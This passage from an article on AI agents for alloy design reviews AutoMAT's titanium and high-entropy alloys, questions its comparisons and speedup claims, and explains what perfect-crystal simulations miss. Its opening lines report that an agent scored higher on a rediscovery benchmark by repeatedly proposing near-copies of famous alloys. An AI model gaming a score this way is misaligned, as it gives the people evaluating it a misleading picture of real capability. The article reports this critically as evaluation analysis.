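But an agent can score well by suggesting compositions close to famous alloys. A version without detailed advice on alloy chemistry scored higher because it kept doing this. For mixtures of FCC and BCC, only 39% of its suggestions were distinct, compared with 100% for the version with advice. The hidden alloys may also have been in the language model's training data. Rediscovering known alloys shows that an agent makes sensible suggestions, but a new alloy has to be made and tested.

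### AutoMAT's cast alloys

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took that step with AutoMAT in *Autonomous Multi-objective Alloy Design through Simulation-guided Optimization*. They wanted a light titanium alloy with a yield strength (the stress at which a metal starts to bend permanently) of about 850 megapascals (MPa).

A language model, GPT-4o, first searched a handbook and picked Ti-185, a commercial alloy of titanium with aluminium, vanadium and iron. Thermo-Calc then estimated the density and strength of similar compositions, and a search program moved step by step towards the best score:

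$$f = \frac{\text{yield strength in MPa}}{e^{\,\text{density in g/cm}^3}}$$

The exponential strongly favours light alloys. Over the five steps that Yang and colleagues list, the predicted strength barely changed, while the density fell from 4.46 to 4.36 g/cm³. The density fell mainly because the search raised the aluminium content from 10% to 16.8%.

Yang and colleagues melted the metals together at least seven times to mix them evenly, cast rods 10 millimetres thick, and cut samples from them to pull apart. They tested each alloy at least three times and measured its density five times.

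| | New alloy, predicted | New alloy, measured | Ti-185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density (g/cm³) | 4.355 | 4.32 | 4.70 |
| Yield strength (MPa) | 772 | 940 | 832 |
| Strength divided by density | 177 | 218 | 177 |
| Stretch before breaking | – | 3.7% | 6.9% |

The new alloy has been made and met both targets, but the comparison with Ti-185 is less certain. Yang and colleagues call the reference density of 4.70 g/cm³ "estimated", so the 8.1% reduction in density compares a measurement with an estimate. If that estimate came from Thermo-Calc, it would be fairer to compare it with the new alloy's predicted density, which gives a reduction of 7.3%. The 13% gain in strength applies to cast metal, but manufacturers normally heat-treat Ti-185, which can raise its strength well above 1,000 MPa. The new alloy also stretches about half as far as Ti-185 before it breaks.

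Yang and colleagues give a strength-to-density ratio of 243 in the table's units, but dividing the yield strength of 940 MPa by the density of 4.32 gives 218. A ratio of 243 would require a strength of about 1,050 MPa, so they may have used the highest stress the metal withstood before breaking instead of the yield strength. Comparisons with other alloys need to use the same measure of strength for all.

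AutoMAT's search led to a good alloy, but its strength model predicted only 772 MPa, which is 18% below the measured 940 MPa and less than the strength of Ti-185. Thermo-Calc's original prediction was 927 MPa, but a correction that Yang and colleagues had fitted to nine handbook alloys lowered it by 155 MPa. One alloy can't show whether the correction usually helps. The original value may have been close by luck, because the calculation left out strengthening by tiny particles of other phases, which Yang and colleagues found in the cast metal.

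For the high-entropy alloy, AutoMAT started from CoCrFeNi with some added aluminium and arrived at 14.5% aluminium, 27% cobalt, 21.5% chromium, 13% iron and 24% nickel. In tests, cast samples had a yield strength 28.2% above that of the starting alloy, and Yang and colleagues say the new alloy remained highly ductile. This result is closer to what users of OptiMat Alloys want, and it shows that an automated search can improve even a well-known family of alloys.

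The claim that AutoMAT shortens discovery "from years to weeks" relies on a comparison with an unlikely alternative. For the titanium alloy, Yang and colleagues assume that a person would calculate all 43,000 candidates by hand at 100 a day. AutoMAT's search needed only 3,161 calculations, and at that rate a person using the same search could finish in 32 days. According to the list of contributions, one author still had to make and test the samples in the laboratory, which typically takes several weeks.

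### What a perfect crystal leaves out

OptiMat Alloys could have calculated the density and stiffness of AutoMAT's high-entropy alloy, but not the yield strength that made the alloy interesting, because it simulates perfect crystals, which contain no dislocations or grain boundaries. Ghafarollahi and Buehler point out in their AtomAgents paper that such defects also determine how a metal fatigues under repeated loads and slowly creeps when hot.

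Grain size alone can double the strength of an alloy. Dislocations have difficulty crossing from one grain to the next, so metals with smaller grains are usually stronger. The Hall–Petch relation describes this for grains of diameter $d$:

$$\sigma_y = \sigma_0 + \frac{k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For the Cantor alloy at room temperature, $\sigma_0$ is about 125 MPa and $k$ is about 500 MPa·µm$^{1/2}$. Grains of 100 micrometres, the size AutoMAT assumes for every alloy, give a yield strength of 175 MPa, and grains of 4 micrometres give 375 MPa. OptiMat Alloys would return identical results for both because the composition and crystal structure are the same.

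Resistance to cracking is even further from what a perfect crystal can show. Alan Griffith calculated the stress needed to extend a crack in a brittle material from the energy $\gamma$ of the two new surfaces and Young's modulus $E$. The resulting toughness is

$$K_c = \sqrt{2\gamma E}$$

With typical values for a metal, a surface energy of 2 joules per square metre and a stiffness of 200 GPa, this comes to 0.9 MPa√m. The Cantor alloy reaches more than 200. Since the energy needed grows with the square of the toughness, tearing the real metal takes about 50,000 times as much energy as creating the surfaces. Nearly all of that energy goes into moving dislocations around the crack.

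Corrosion, wear and behaviour during casting also need other models or experiments. Some compositions are hard to melt together. The tungsten-rich alloy that Hu and Turlo simulated contains chromium, iron, cobalt and nickel, which all boil below tungsten's melting point of 3,422 °C. Sputtering avoids this problem by depositing the metals atom by atom. Making a solid piece would require slowly dissolving the tungsten in the other molten metals or pressing and heating mixed powders, and either method could leave the metals unevenly mixed.
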